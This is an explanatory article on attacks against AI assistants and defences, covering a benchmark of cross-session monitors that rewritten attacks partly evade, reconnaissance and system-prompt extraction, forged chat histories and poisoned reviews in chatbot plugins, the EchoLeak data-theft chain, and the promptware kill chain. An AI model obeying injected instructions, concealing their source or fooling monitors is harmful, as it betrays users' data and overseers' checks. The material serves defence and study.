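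Azarafrooz built a benchmark to measure how well monitors detect attacks. It has 26 attack scenarios and 28 harmless ones, half of which resemble an attack in outline, such as a long run of routine approvals followed by one more request. Each scenario gives the assistant a role, such as customer support, and rules that define a violation. The benchmark has about 1,100 sessions, and only 109 messages belong to an attack.

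Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the monitor in each of three setups. It judged each session alone, read the full log of all sessions at once, or read a memory of up to 50 messages that a ranking program had picked as the most unusual.

Azarafrooz then made the test harder by having a stronger model rewrite the sessions that had looked suspicious on their own. The model had up to six tries to make each session look harmless while keeping details such as file names and web addresses, and it succeeded with 90 of 113 sessions.

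| What the monitor read | Attacks caught, original | Attacks caught, rewritten | False alarms, ordinary | False alarms, attack-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Small ranked memory | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The monitor in the first row also raised an alarm on most of the harmless scenarios that resembled attacks, which makes its perfect score less impressive. The score also means that at least one session in each original attack gave the attack away, so those attacks were not really hidden. The 12 scenarios in which no single session set off the monitor appeared only after the rewriting. The rewriter worked against this same monitor, so the fall in the monitor's score to 14 was partly a result of how the test was designed.

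A monitor that read the full log caught five of those 12 scenarios but missed six others that were caught when sessions were judged one by one. The logs fitted easily into the model's input, so nothing was cut off for length. Azarafrooz's explanation is that a few odd sessions among dozens of apparently authorised ones look like routine work with some noise.

The small memory did best overall. Azarafrooz's lists of missed scenarios imply that it caught six of the 12 attacks that can only be detected by looking across sessions, while the full log caught five. Most of its lead came from the other 14 attacks, of which it caught 13 and the full log caught eight. It seems to help mainly by removing harmless material.

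Azarafrooz warns that with so few scenarios, the margins of error are wider than most of the differences. The data are synthetic, and the language models that judged and rewrote the sessions all came from Anthropic. The result for the small memory also doesn't show that the alarm would have come before the harm.

A monitor that reads conversations also reads text that an attacker wrote. In some of the benchmark's scenarios, the attacker adds a final session addressed to the reviewer, claiming that the earlier sessions were an authorised exercise. The benchmark counts it as a miss if the monitor drops the alarm because of this claim. A real monitoring system should also keep the alarm until the claim has been checked outside the conversation.

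Linking sessions also depends on knowing which ones come from the same person. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes searching past requests for pieces of a common goal, but acknowledges that an attacker could evade this search by using several accounts. An anonymous visitor to a public chatbot may be able to evade it just by opening a new browser window.

### The price of keeping conversations

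To detect misuse across sessions, an organisation has to keep conversations and search them. Those conversations may include private information, such as a customer's address, a medical question or a password pasted in by mistake. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log, with retrieved personal data and details of access tokens, itself becomes a valuable target. CodeWall could reach the chats stored in McKinsey's Lilli, and the Drift attackers searched support records for credentials.

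The law also gives reasons both to keep logs and to limit them. Surapani and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act provides for automatic event logs in systems it classes as high-risk, while data protection law requires a lawful basis for holding personal data.

The organisation can resolve part of the conflict by storing facts about a tool call separately from the text around it. To establish who opened an order, an investigator needs the customer's ID, the order number and the result, but not the delivery address. Microsoft similarly keeps a reference to the conversation in its audit log and the text in a separate store, where an organisation can set the retention period to zero days. Investigators could then still learn that a conversation took place and who took part, but not what anyone had asked the assistant to do.

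One compromise is to keep the short records for a long time and the text for a few weeks, encrypted and open to few people. Choosing the number of weeks is hard. The ServiceNow and Copilot faults both became known long after an attacker could first have used them, and by then a short retention period would have erased the conversations that might have shown whether anyone had.

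## Reconnaissance: what an outsider can learn from an assistant

Reconnaissance is gathering information about a system to plan an attack. According to MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, this includes information about the target's staff and business as well as its network and software. Much of this activity looks like ordinary curiosity, so a monitor has little reason to flag it.

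Reconnaissance differs from data theft in that it gathers knowledge for a later step. The Drift attackers, for example, studied Cloudflare's records for several days before they copied any. Some information can serve both purposes. A criminal might sell a stolen staff list or use it to choose whom to impersonate.

An outsider can learn about the assistant itself, including its endpoints, model, system prompt and tools. CodeWall gained this kind of knowledge about Lilli from its public API documentation. An outsider may also use the assistant to learn about the organisation's people, documents and internal systems.

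### From a script file to a staff directory

News coverage of the Lilli case prompted the consultancy Security Research Labs to examine another large organisation's public assistant. *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, by Rehme, Piontek and Marx, describes the findings without naming the organisation, which has since fixed the flaws.

The assistant's web page loaded a script, a program that runs in the visitor's browser and that anyone can read. The script contained the address of the server behind the assistant. This is common and often unavoidable, because the browser needs that address to send messages.

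The testers sent that server a malformed request without logging in. The server used Django, a popular web framework, and someone had left its debug mode on. In this mode, an error produces a page that shows the program's internal values to help programmers find the fault. The page listed every endpoint on the server and showed the system prompt and the administrator's username and password.

The testers used the password to log in to Django's standard administration panel, which did not require a second factor. They could read every conversation and uploaded file, change user accounts and alter the assistant's settings. The panel also displayed working access tokens from Microsoft Entra ID, the organisation's identity service, belonging to people who had signed in to the assistant. One token could be used to look up anyone in the organisation's directory, which held millions of accounts.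 The testers confirmed this with a sample request that returned complete profile data.

The testers moved from reconnaissance to intrusion when they logged in with the administrator's password and began acting with the administrator's authority. Until then, they had read only what the server would send to anyone, though it should not have sent the password. MITRE makes a similar distinction in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to a copy on PromptRiskDB, ATLAS uses "discovery" for techniques that attackers often use to gather information after breaking in.

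One repair could have broken almost every link in this chain:

| Step | What the testers gained | Repair that would have broken the link |
|---|---|---|
| Read the public script file | The server's address | No dependable one, since the browser needs the address |
| Sent a malformed request | An error page with internal values | Turn off debug mode |
| Read the error page | The administrator's password | Keep the password out of the program's settings |
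| Logged in to the panel | Conversations, files and controls | Require a second factor |
| Opened the stored tokens | Users' working access tokens | Encrypt the tokens and never display them |
| Used one token | Access to profiles across the directory | Limit each token to its user's own profile |

Fixing one weakness would not always have blocked the whole attack. Rehme and colleagues remark that the administrator's password was so common that they could have found it on Wikipedia's list of popular passwords. The panel did not limit login attempts, so an attacker might have guessed the password even with debug mode off. A second authentication factor would have prevented logins with either a guessed or a leaked password. Limiting the tokens would have protected the directory but left the conversations exposed.

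Debug pages often count as minor findings. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws in the consumer version of Copilot, lists them among the issues that typically earn nothing. But it also offers up to $12,000 for reporting a critical information disclosure. An error page that shows only function names is much less serious than one that shows an administrator's password.

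None of the steps involved a message to the model, so the attack would have left no trace in a log of conversations. As with Lilli, the flaws were ordinary web flaws. The assistant made them more serious because it had collected tokens for another system. Rehme and colleagues also blame rushed AI projects. This is plausible, but a single case can't show that such projects are less secure than other rushed software.

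Other people are searching for exposed AI servers too. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* quotes figures from GreyNoise, which tracks internet scanning. Over eleven days from 28 December 2025, searchers using two network addresses probed at least 73 model endpoints in 80,469 sessions, looking for misconfigured servers. They may have been researchers, but Zenity Labs considers another campaign from the same period more likely to be the work of attackers.

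### Asking the assistant about itself

An outsider may be able to learn which tools an agent has without examining the server. MITRE's *Discover AI Agent Configuration* notes that an attacker can simply ask the agent. MITRE's *Tool Definitions* explains that the answer can reveal which data the agent can reach and whether it can send data out, such as by email. An attacker can then concentrate on the most promising agents.

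Akamai, an internet infrastructure and security company, tested how readily public assistants answer such questions by putting simple ones to assistants on more than 170 websites. All of the assistants were built with products from specialist vendors.

| Subject of the question | Prompts that got an answer | What the answers said |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant can do | 85% | Often tasks, product areas or examples |
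| What it may not do | 40% | Often kinds of request it must refuse |
| Whether it can search documents | 54% | All said yes |
| Whether it takes in material from systems such as ticketing | 56% | 37% of the answers said yes |
| Whether it has access to private data | 73% | None said yes |
| Whether it can act through tools | 45% | 24% of the answers said yes |

These percentages include answers of "no", so they do not measure leaks. Only about 11% of the replies to the question about tools said the assistant had any. The 85% figure is even less alarming, since customers need to know what a chatbot can do.

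An assistant's description of itself may also be wrong. Akamai checked some of the assistants by hand and found that a few must have had sensitive information to do the tasks they offered, despite answering that they had none. An answer can also list a tool that the model lacks, so an attacker has to test the answers.

Akamai calls its results a lower bound because it asked simple questions and used no tricks. A determined attacker could probably learn more. Cloud Security Alliance's *A Copilot Studio Story* describes a demonstration in which one email to a support inbox made the agent reading it reply with the exact names of its tools, including an internal search tool that Copilot Studio uses.

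### A chatbot that led to its database

*Dumping a Database with an AI Chatbot* (Pandya, 2024) describes an authorised test in which a tester asked an assistant questions like these, first getting it to describe itself and eventually reaching the organisation's data. The test was for Synack, which has outside testers look for flaws in its clients' systems. Pandya does not name the client.

Pandya found a login page and got in by typing "admin" as the username, though any other username also worked. The login led to a chatbot. Pandya did not know what it was for, so asked what it could do. The chatbot replied that it could look up employee data and run SQL queries.

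Pandya asked the chatbot how many departments the organisation had, and it queried the database and answered 73. It then ran a query Pandya had written. At Pandya's request it also listed the database's tables, one of which held records about people. Pandya retrieved ten rows from that table as proof and reported the flaw, and later found that the chatbot could also read files on the database's server.

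The number of departments and the table names are details about the organisation that could help someone plan a theft. The ten rows were the kind of data a thief would want. But an outsider following this route would already have broken in at the login page, so in MITRE's terms the questions were discovery rather than reconnaissance.

The chatbot's description of itself saved Pandya time, but hiding it would have fixed little, because the question about departments would have revealed the database connection anyway. The login should have checked a password, and the chatbot should have used a database account limited to the information its users were allowed to see. Instead it used an account called "postgres", the usual name for the account with unrestricted access in PostgreSQL, a common type of database.

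### Searching a company from inside

An intruder who has taken over an employee's account can use the employee's assistant to search the company's files. Pen Test Partners has done this in authorised attacks on clients, using the Copilot agents that come with Microsoft's document service SharePoint. Its testers found passwords and old penetration test reports, from which an attacker may learn where to look for weaknesses.

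Varonis' *Your AI Assistant Is an Attacker's Favorite Recon Tool* argues that a stolen account is worth more to criminals if it includes Copilot, because they need no other search software. Varonis predicts that sellers will start charging extra for such accounts.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Penetration Test Asks Questions About Copilot Access to SharePoint Online* (2025) responds to Pen Test Partners by arguing that administrators can already limit what an attacker finds through Copilot. They can correct file permissions, set data protection rules for Copilot and keep confidential sites out of its searches. Requiring a second factor at sign-in also makes accounts harder to steal. According to the article, though, these controls are worthless if nobody turns them on.

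Correct file permissions do the most to limit what an intruder can find, because they apply to every way of searching. If thousands of employees can open a document that contains a password, an intruder using one of their accounts could find it even without Copilot. Copilot mainly shortens the search, which matters when an intruder has only a few hours before someone notices.

### Whether a leaked system prompt is a vulnerability

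System prompts are a common target of reconnaissance, but specialists disagree about whether leaking one is a vulnerability. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a widely used list of risks in applications built on language models. According to its entry *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, the prompt "should not be considered a secret". A developer who puts a password in the prompt, or relies only on the model to follow a rule there about who may see which order, has made a mistake that hiding the prompt does not correct.

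Developers may also be unable to keep the system prompt hidden. *Just Ask* (2026) describes a coding agent that recovered system prompts from leading models through conversation alone. In one comparison, the recovered text differed in wording but contained the same instructions, which would be enough for most attackers. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of the rules by watching how the assistant responds. Microsoft does not normally pay a bounty for leaking Copilot's prompt, which fits this view.

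A prompt can, however, contain details useful to an attacker. OWASP's own examples include the type of database behind a tool and the powers of each user role. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* describes a hypothetical support chatbot whose prompt contains the internal code for premium customers, which an attacker could use to pose as a premium customer. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty* lists prompt leaks among its examples of AI security vulnerabilities, and MITRE's *Extract LLM System Prompt* notes that a prompt can also be valuable intellectual property.

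At least one prompt leak has an official vulnerability entry. Open WebUI, a program that organisations can use to run their own chat assistants, sent the administrators' system prompts to the browser of every logged-in user. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2741* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity, 6.5 out of 10, and lists version 0.8.9 as the fix. Ordinary code sent the prompts, so nobody had to trick a model into revealing them. Developers can reliably fix that kind of leak, but they can't guarantee that a model will never repeat its instructions.

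A leaked prompt is more useful to an attacker when only the model enforces the prompt's rules. OWASP describes a bank chatbot whose prompt mentions a daily transaction limit of $5,000, and warns that attackers could use this information to bypass the limit. That would work only if the bank relied on the model to enforce it. If the payment system checks every transaction, the attacker learns only the amount of the limit, which the bank may well publish in its terms and conditions.

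OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the new edition has a category called "hidden context exposure", which also covers developer instructions, policies and tool descriptions. Developers should assume that outsiders can discover all of this. SecureFlag grades such leaks from informational, when the text contains nothing sensitive, to critical, when the text contains a working credential or access depends on keeping the text secret.

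This grading settles most of the disagreement. A developer can apply it by imagining the system prompt published on the company's website. If strangers could then open records or take actions that they couldn't before, the company has a serious flaw, and hiding the prompt would not repair it. If they could only word their requests better, a leak would help them only slightly.

*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) finds that existing attacks are less successful at extracting system prompts when the prompt is long and highly structured, or when the service hides part of the model's output. These conditions may slow an attacker down, but they don't make a long prompt a safe place to store a password.

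### What refusals and error messages reveal

Even an attacker who never sees the prompt can learn from failed requests. Suppose a travel assistant refuses to issue a ticket because "the payments tool has not returned an approved transaction". The attacker now knows that a payments tool exists and which condition the assistant checks.

In *From Recon to Free Flights*, Amit (2026) uses a fictional travel agent to show how an attacker can combine such details. The attacker makes borderline requests and works out the booking rules from the refusals. Direct questions and detailed error messages can reveal the names of the tools. The attacker then makes a genuine test purchase to see what a payment record looks like. When the attacker puts an invented payment record into the conversation, the assistant books a flight that nobody has paid for.

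The flight system accepted the invented transaction number because it relied on the assistant to check it. Amit's main fix is to have the flight system look up the number in the payments database. The attacker would still know the rules and the tools, but the booking would fail. The travel agent is fictional, so the demonstration shows how an attacker could combine these details but doesn't measure how often the method works on real assistants.

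Developers can also reveal less when a request fails. They can give the user a reference number and keep the technical details in a log that only staff can read. Lilli's detailed error messages helped CodeWall's agent break in. Refusals are harder to shorten because honest customers need to know what to do next, but an assistant can say "Please pay before I issue the ticket" without naming a tool.

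Even short refusals reveal information, because an attacker can compare which requests succeed and which fail. SecureFlag recommends limiting how many requests a user can make, which slows the attacker down and gives staff more time to notice. Anonymous visitors can evade such a limit more easily.

Akamai plans to sell a detector for this kind of probing. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, acknowledges that each question may look harmless and that only the answers together form a plan. A customer may also ask what a chatbot can do and why it refused a refund. Blocking everyone who asks would turn away many honest users, so an organisation may do better to record the questions and give them more weight if the same visitor later tries something forbidden.

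## Prompt injection: text that the assistant takes as instructions

Once attackers know which tools an assistant has, they still need a way to make it use them. Costello did this with ServiceNow's agent by posing as an administrator. In prompt injection, an attacker supplies text that makes the model follow instructions its developer did not intend, which requires no false identity.

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the chat. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts them in something the model will read, such as an email, a web page or a product review, and the user may not know they are there. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a recruiter's assistant that scores job applications. An applicant with no access to the assistant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does so.

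A direct injection runs in the attacker's own session, so in a well-built system it reaches only what that session allows. An indirect injection runs in the victim's session, so it can use the victim's access to mail, files and customer records. It also takes less effort per victim, because one poisoned page can affect everyone whose assistant reads it.

### What does not count as prompt injection

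Kaya and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking by the parties involved, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In jailbreaking, a user tries to get past the safeguards of the company that trained the model, for example to obtain instructions for making a weapon. Prompt injection also involves a developer who has built an application on the model, and the attacker wants to override that developer's instructions. The request itself may be harmless. For example, writing a short program is a normal task for ChatGPT, but a shop that pays for every answer does not want its chatbot to write programs for visitors.

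*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) instead defines injection as getting the text into the model's input, and jailbreaking as getting the model past a limit that would otherwise make it refuse. An attack may need both. The division by parties is more useful for deciding who should fix a problem, since only the model's maker can retrain it, while the developer controls the tools.

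Database injection, the flaw in McKinsey's Lilli, does not require a language model. An attacker can combine it with prompt injection by getting a model to write a harmful database query, but each flaw needs its own fix.

An assistant granting a request it was built to grant is not injection either. ServiceNow's agent did this for the supposed administrator, and the failure was in authentication. The chatbot that AppSec Labs tested is a borderline case. Its developers presumably did not intend the model to request a list of all users, so the testers' message fits the definition of direct injection, even though an ordinary authorisation check would have stopped it.

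### One stream of text

A language model has no equivalent of the usual protection against SQL injection, which is to send data separately from commands. The model receives the system prompt, the user's message and any retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens (word fragments) and, as David C notes, only ever predicts the next token from that sequence.

The role labels on messages are tokens too. Models are trained to give system messages more weight, a ranking known as the instruction hierarchy. This ranking relies on the labels, and no code enforces it. Kaya and colleagues point out that changing a single label from "user" to "system" can give an attacker's text the same authority as the developer's. Training does not prepare the model for this, because the training examples are built on the assumption that the labels are correct.

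David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010. They became rare on websites only after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their applications.

The argument shows that the design of current models cannot guarantee safety, but not that attacks must succeed often, and it may not apply to every future model. Brodt and colleagues cite experimental model designs that encode instructions and data differently, so the model does not have to infer the distinction from the text.

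### Seventeen chatbot plugins on 10,000 websites

The role labels can help only if the software around the model uses them correctly. Kaya and colleagues, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined whether chatbot plugins do this. They searched the plugin directory of WordPress, the most widely used software for building websites, and got 116 results. They kept seven that worked, had at least 50 installations and let site owners add their own content, then added ten commercial plugins that work on any website.

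The researchers looked for sites that used the plugins by searching the web archive Common Crawl for a piece of code that each plugin leaves in the page. The archive covered 38.3 million domains in August 2024. They found 10,417 sites, most of them small, but 783 ranked among the million most popular on the web. Local governments, universities and international airports were among the users.

The researchers installed each plugin on a test site and inspected its traffic. Eight plugins, used by about 8,000 of the sites in total, accepted the chat history from the visitor's browser without checking it. All eight let a visitor forge messages from the assistant, and seven also accepted forged messages with the system label, which the model treats as coming from the developer.

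The team tested 300 randomly chosen sites that used the most popular plugin. When asked for the system prompt, 1% of the chatbots revealed it. Adding a forged system message raised this to 56%, and adding a forged assistant message raised it to 55%. At least one of the two forgeries worked on 219 sites.

This comparison exaggerates the effect of forgery, because the plain question contained no attack at all. A laboratory experiment made a fairer comparison by sending the attack both as an ordinary user message and as a forged one. The researchers built a chatbot for a water-bottle shop, using 35 real product pages, and ran it on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They tried three attacks:

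- getting the chatbot to reveal its system prompt
- getting it to write a program, which they call task hijacking
- getting it to misuse a tool that notifies staff on Slack, which they call tool hijacking

They also varied the system prompt, using versions based on ones they had found on live sites. The lenient version told the chatbot to act as a sales agent. The strict version forbade tasks outside that role, and a third version also explicitly banned programming. Each model had ten tries in each setting. The table gives the average success rates over all 11 models.

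| Attack | How the attack text arrived | Lenient prompt | Strict prompt | Strict prompt that bans programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | User message | 28% | 0% | 1% |
| Reveal the system prompt | Forged assistant message | 41% | 38% | 42% |
| Write a program | User message | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Write a program | Forged assistant message | 59% | 38% | 15% |
| Misuse the Slack tool | User message | 37% | 38% | 37% |
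| Misuse the Slack tool | Forged assistant message | 48% | 67% | 71% |

Only the five OpenAI models accepted extra system messages in the middle of a conversation. With the lenient prompt, a forged system message made them write the program in 49 of 50 tries. The same models refused all 50 times when the attack came as a user message.

Kaya and colleagues say that forged histories make attacks three to eight times as effective. For programming, a forged assistant message raised the success rate about sixfold under the lenient prompt, which is within that range. For tool misuse, forgery at most doubled the rate, which is below the range, but the attacks succeeded more than a third of the time even without forgery.

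### Why strict prompts did not protect the tool

The strict prompts stopped every ordinary user message that asked for a program. They made no difference when a user message attacked the Slack tool, and forged messages succeeded more often under the strict prompts than under the lenient one.

The likely reason is that a ban on unrelated tasks gives the model no ground for refusing a request that resembles its job. Writing a program is plainly not part of selling water bottles, but this chatbot was supposed to alert one Slack channel when a visitor mentioned certain topics. The attacker asked for the same kind of message, but sent to a channel that the whole company could read and containing a malicious web address. The system prompt's general rules did not cover these details of the tool call.

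The researchers then had a language model rewrite the tool's instructions, adding rules such as using only the preset channel. Attack success fell by 40–75%. This change takes little effort, but it works only if the model obeys the rules. A developer could instead set the channel in ordinary code, so that no wording in the chat could send the notification elsewhere. Salesforce's order lookup similarly takes the customer ID from a stored variable.

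Site owners adopted tools quickly. The most popular plugin introduced them in February 2025, and by April the researchers found 144 chatbots with at least one active tool. Developers had added their own tools to 42 of these chatbots, for example to track orders.

### Customer reviews as a way in

Fifteen of the 17 plugins can collect text from the owner's website so that the chatbot can answer questions about it. They do not distinguish the shop's own descriptions from text written by customers. Seven of them give the collected text to the model with the system label, which gives a stranger's review the same authority as the developer's instructions.

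To find out how many shops this affects without planting anything on real sites, the researchers picked 100 shops at random whose chatbots used the most popular plugin. Of these, 41 let customers post reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them. The researchers asked those 36 chatbots about existing reviews, for example why a particular customer had complained. Thirteen answered with details from the reviews.

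The 13% figure covers only shops that use this one plugin. It counts shops where a review can reach the model, but the researchers did not check whether an attack would have succeeded. The true share may be higher, since they asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots refused to discuss customers.

In a laboratory test of the attack, a planted comment contained instructions for the water-bottle chatbot to search the web for a rival brand and show the results to a customer. The success rate depended heavily on how the software passed the comment to the model. When the software added the comment to the end of the system prompt, the attack succeeded 41% of the time with the lenient prompt and 35% with the strict one. When it passed on the comment as the output of a tool, which models are trained to trust least, the rates fell to 13% and 6%.

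Some larger models did worse than smaller ones when the comment was part of the system prompt. Kaya and colleagues suggest that these models are better at following instructions in general, including an attacker's.

The researchers told the makers of the eight plugins about the forged histories in October 2024. By December, the most popular plugin had moved the history to its server. Another maker replied that some customers' workflows depend on editing messages, and added only a warning in the log. The makers of the two most popular plugins had taken no action on the reviews when the researchers published. A site owner can leave the reviews out of the chatbot's material, and the researchers wrote a program that finds the parts of a page where customers post. In a trial on ten shops, the program made one mistake and cost about five cents a page.

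These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are now out of date. The plugins' faults do not depend on the model, although a better model may resist more of the attacks that reach it.

### EchoLeak

Most of the website chatbots had access to little that an attacker could steal, but Microsoft 365 Copilot can search an employee's email, files and Teams messages. Although only employees can chat with it, an outsider can get text to it by emailing an employee.

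Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how researchers at Aim Labs, part of a company that sells AI security products, turned this into a way of stealing data. The catalogue number of the flaw is CVE-2025-32711. The attack had four steps, each of which got past a safeguard or used a normal feature:

1. The attacker sent an employee an email with instructions for the model. The wording seemed to address the human recipient and did not mention AI, so Microsoft's injection filter let it through. The email was long and touched on many office topics, which made Copilot's search more likely to select it.
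2. Later, the employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot retrieved the email together with internal documents and put them all in the model's input.
3. The model followed the email's instructions. It chose the most sensitive information in its input and wrote it into the address of an image in its answer. Copilot normally removed links to outside addresses, but its filter did not recognise a less common way of writing them.
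4. The employee's browser tried to load the image. Microsoft's content security policy allowed images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Teams service that would fetch any other address on request. The service passed the request, including the stolen data, to the attacker's server.

The employee did not have to open the email or click anything. The email also included an instruction not to mention it, so the employee could not tell from the answer that the email was its source.

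Copilot acted as a confused deputy, acting on a stranger's behalf with the employee's right to read internal documents. The login restricted who could chat with the assistant, but outsiders could still reach it through the inbox. The attacker could obtain only what was already in the model's input, such as the conversation so far and the documents retrieved for that question, and could not browse the company's files freely.

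Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft said no customers were affected. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls this the first real-world attack of its kind, where "real-world" means that the flaw was in a real product, as nobody is known to have lost data. Willison (2025) treats EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. All of them combine what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out.

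Willison's description helps developers choose a repair, because removing any one of the three conditions stops the theft. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping emails from outside senders apart from internal documents, which would remove the attacker's text but also make Copilot less useful to an employee who wants to compare a customer's email with the contract. Blocking the routes by which data can leave interferes less with such work. The link filter and the list of approved addresses are ordinary code, and once the browser cannot contact an unapproved server, the data stays inside even if the model follows the instructions in the email. Developers still have to find every route, and Microsoft had missed two.

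### Whether injections behave like malware

Brodt and colleagues think that "prompt injection" has become too narrow a name for attacks like EchoLeak. They propose "promptware", meaning malware that consists of prompts. Security specialists often divide an intrusion into a sequence of stages called a kill chain, and the paper describes seven for promptware:

- Initial access: the attacker's text enters the model's input.
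- Privilege escalation: the text gets the model past a restriction.
- Reconnaissance: the text makes the model work out what it can reach.
- Persistence: the text stays in a mailbox, document or memory and takes effect again later.
- Command and control: the attacker sends new instructions while the attack is running.
- Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other users, agents or programs.
- Action on objective: the attacker steals data, moves money or does other harm.

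The researchers applied this scheme to 36 cases from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three cases from 2023 went through four or more stages. Seven of the 12 from 2024 did, as did 15 of the 21 from 2025 and early 2026. No case went through more than five stages.

Some of these attacks resemble malware. In a 2024 demonstration called Morris II, an email made an email assistant copy the attacker's instructions into its outgoing messages, which spread them to other people's assistants like a computer worm. In another demonstration, the attacker got ChatGPT to store an instruction in its memory to keep fetching new commands from a web page. ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, started with a public form for sales enquiries. Text entered in the form went into the customer database, where the company's assistant later read it. Salesforce still trusted a domain whose registration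 had expired, so the researchers bought it for $5 and sent customer data out through it.

The comparison is weak in other respects. Only two of the 36 cases, the ChatGPT memory attack and Varonis's Reprompt, achieved command and control through prompts. Several others used an injection to run code on a machine and then installed conventional malware, which carried out the rest of the attack. Malware also runs the same way each time, whereas a model may follow a piece of text once and ignore it the next time.

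The number of stages also depends on how broadly each stage is defined. EchoLeak could be described as one email and one leak. It counts as a four-stage attack partly because an email waiting in an inbox is classed as persistence, and because Copilot putting outside emails and internal files into the same input is classed as privilege escalation.

The rise over time is weak evidence that criminals' attacks are becoming more elaborate. The researchers chose prominent cases, and most were demonstrations by security specialists, who had more capable assistants to test each year. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP still ranked prompt injection first in its August 2026 list of LLM risks, although few incidents had occurred.

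The scheme is more convincing as a guide to defence. If an attack needs several stages, a developer who cannot prevent the injection can still block a later stage. Limits on what an assistant may write to memory would have blocked the ChatGPT attack, and removing the expired domain from the trusted list would have blocked ForcedLeak.

### How often injections succeed now

Developers publish injection test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI's figures of 7 October 2026 show that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for resisting direct injection and 97.13% for resisting indirect injection. About one direct attempt in 10,000 succeeded, compared with about one indirect attempt in 35.

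The indirect figure matters more for an assistant that reads outsiders' email. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 24 emails. Real attempts are not independent, because repeating a failed wording may achieve nothing and an attacker who learns from each failure may succeed sooner.

Anthropic's models have also improved quickly. Digital Applied (2026), citing the June 2026 system card, reports that adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the model's responses, succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks. The rate for the earlier Opus 4.8 was 2.09%. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a summary of the September card, says resistance to indirect injection improved again.

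Outside testers have found the same trend. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran a benchmark of 19 scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of an earlier 2026 card, reports that single attempts succeeded 0.1% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview, compared with about 18% for Opus 4.6. With 100 attempts, the rate for Mythos Preview was still near zero. In June Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

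Other tests still find weaknesses in the newest models. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a coding agent that scored 0.00% in a commissioned test. A researcher's targeted attack on the agent later succeeded in roughly 60–80% of a small number of tries.

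These results are compatible because each rate applies to a particular set of attacks, tasks and tools. They show that simple injections now rarely work on the best models. But many organisations run older or cheaper models, and a low average success rate is a poor guide to how well a new attack designed for one target would work.

### What each defence can guarantee

Most available defences against prompt injection only lower the success rate of attacks, which is fundamentally different from making an operation impossible.

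| Defence | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to resist | Nothing about any single input | A new kind of attack may work |
| Filtering the input | At most, that listed patterns stay out | The attacker rewords the text |
| Labelling outside text as data | Nothing, since the model may disregard the label | The model follows the text anyway |
| Fixing the plan before the model reads outside text | The text cannot add a tool call to that plan | It can alter the answer or the details of a planned call |
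| Giving outside text to a separate model without tools | The model that reads the text cannot act on it | Its output may be false or misleading |
| Removing tools and permissions | The assistant cannot perform the removed operation | An attacker can misuse whatever remains |

Training has probably contributed most to the recent fall in attack success rates, and it costs the organisation using the model nothing. But *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may be mostly one attack repeated with small changes.

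Filters are easy to add, but someone has to keep updating them. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. EchoLeak got past a trained filter by sounding like ordinary office mail. A filter that examines only incoming text may also miss text that becomes harmful later, such as the bank payment references that a model turned back into code.

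Developers can label retrieved text by putting tags around it or giving it the tool role. Both methods helped in the plugin study, though the tags helped only moderately, and more with some models than others. Developers should still use labels because they take almost no effort to add, but the labels remain part of the same single stream of text.

With a fixed plan, the software around the model works out the steps from the user's request alone and carries out only those steps. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise the day's email and save the summary as a note. The plan is to read the mail, summarise it and save a note. If an email contains an instruction to forward a contract, the software will not forward it, because the plan has no step for sending mail. The email could still distort the summary.

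This protection is weaker when the task requires sending something. If the employee asks the assistant to answer every customer's question, the plan has to include sending replies, and a customer's email legitimately influences what those replies say. Brodt and colleagues also describe how an attacker can get round the plan by injecting an instruction for the model to wait for a later message from the user. When that message arrives, the software draws up a new plan with the injected text already in the conversation.

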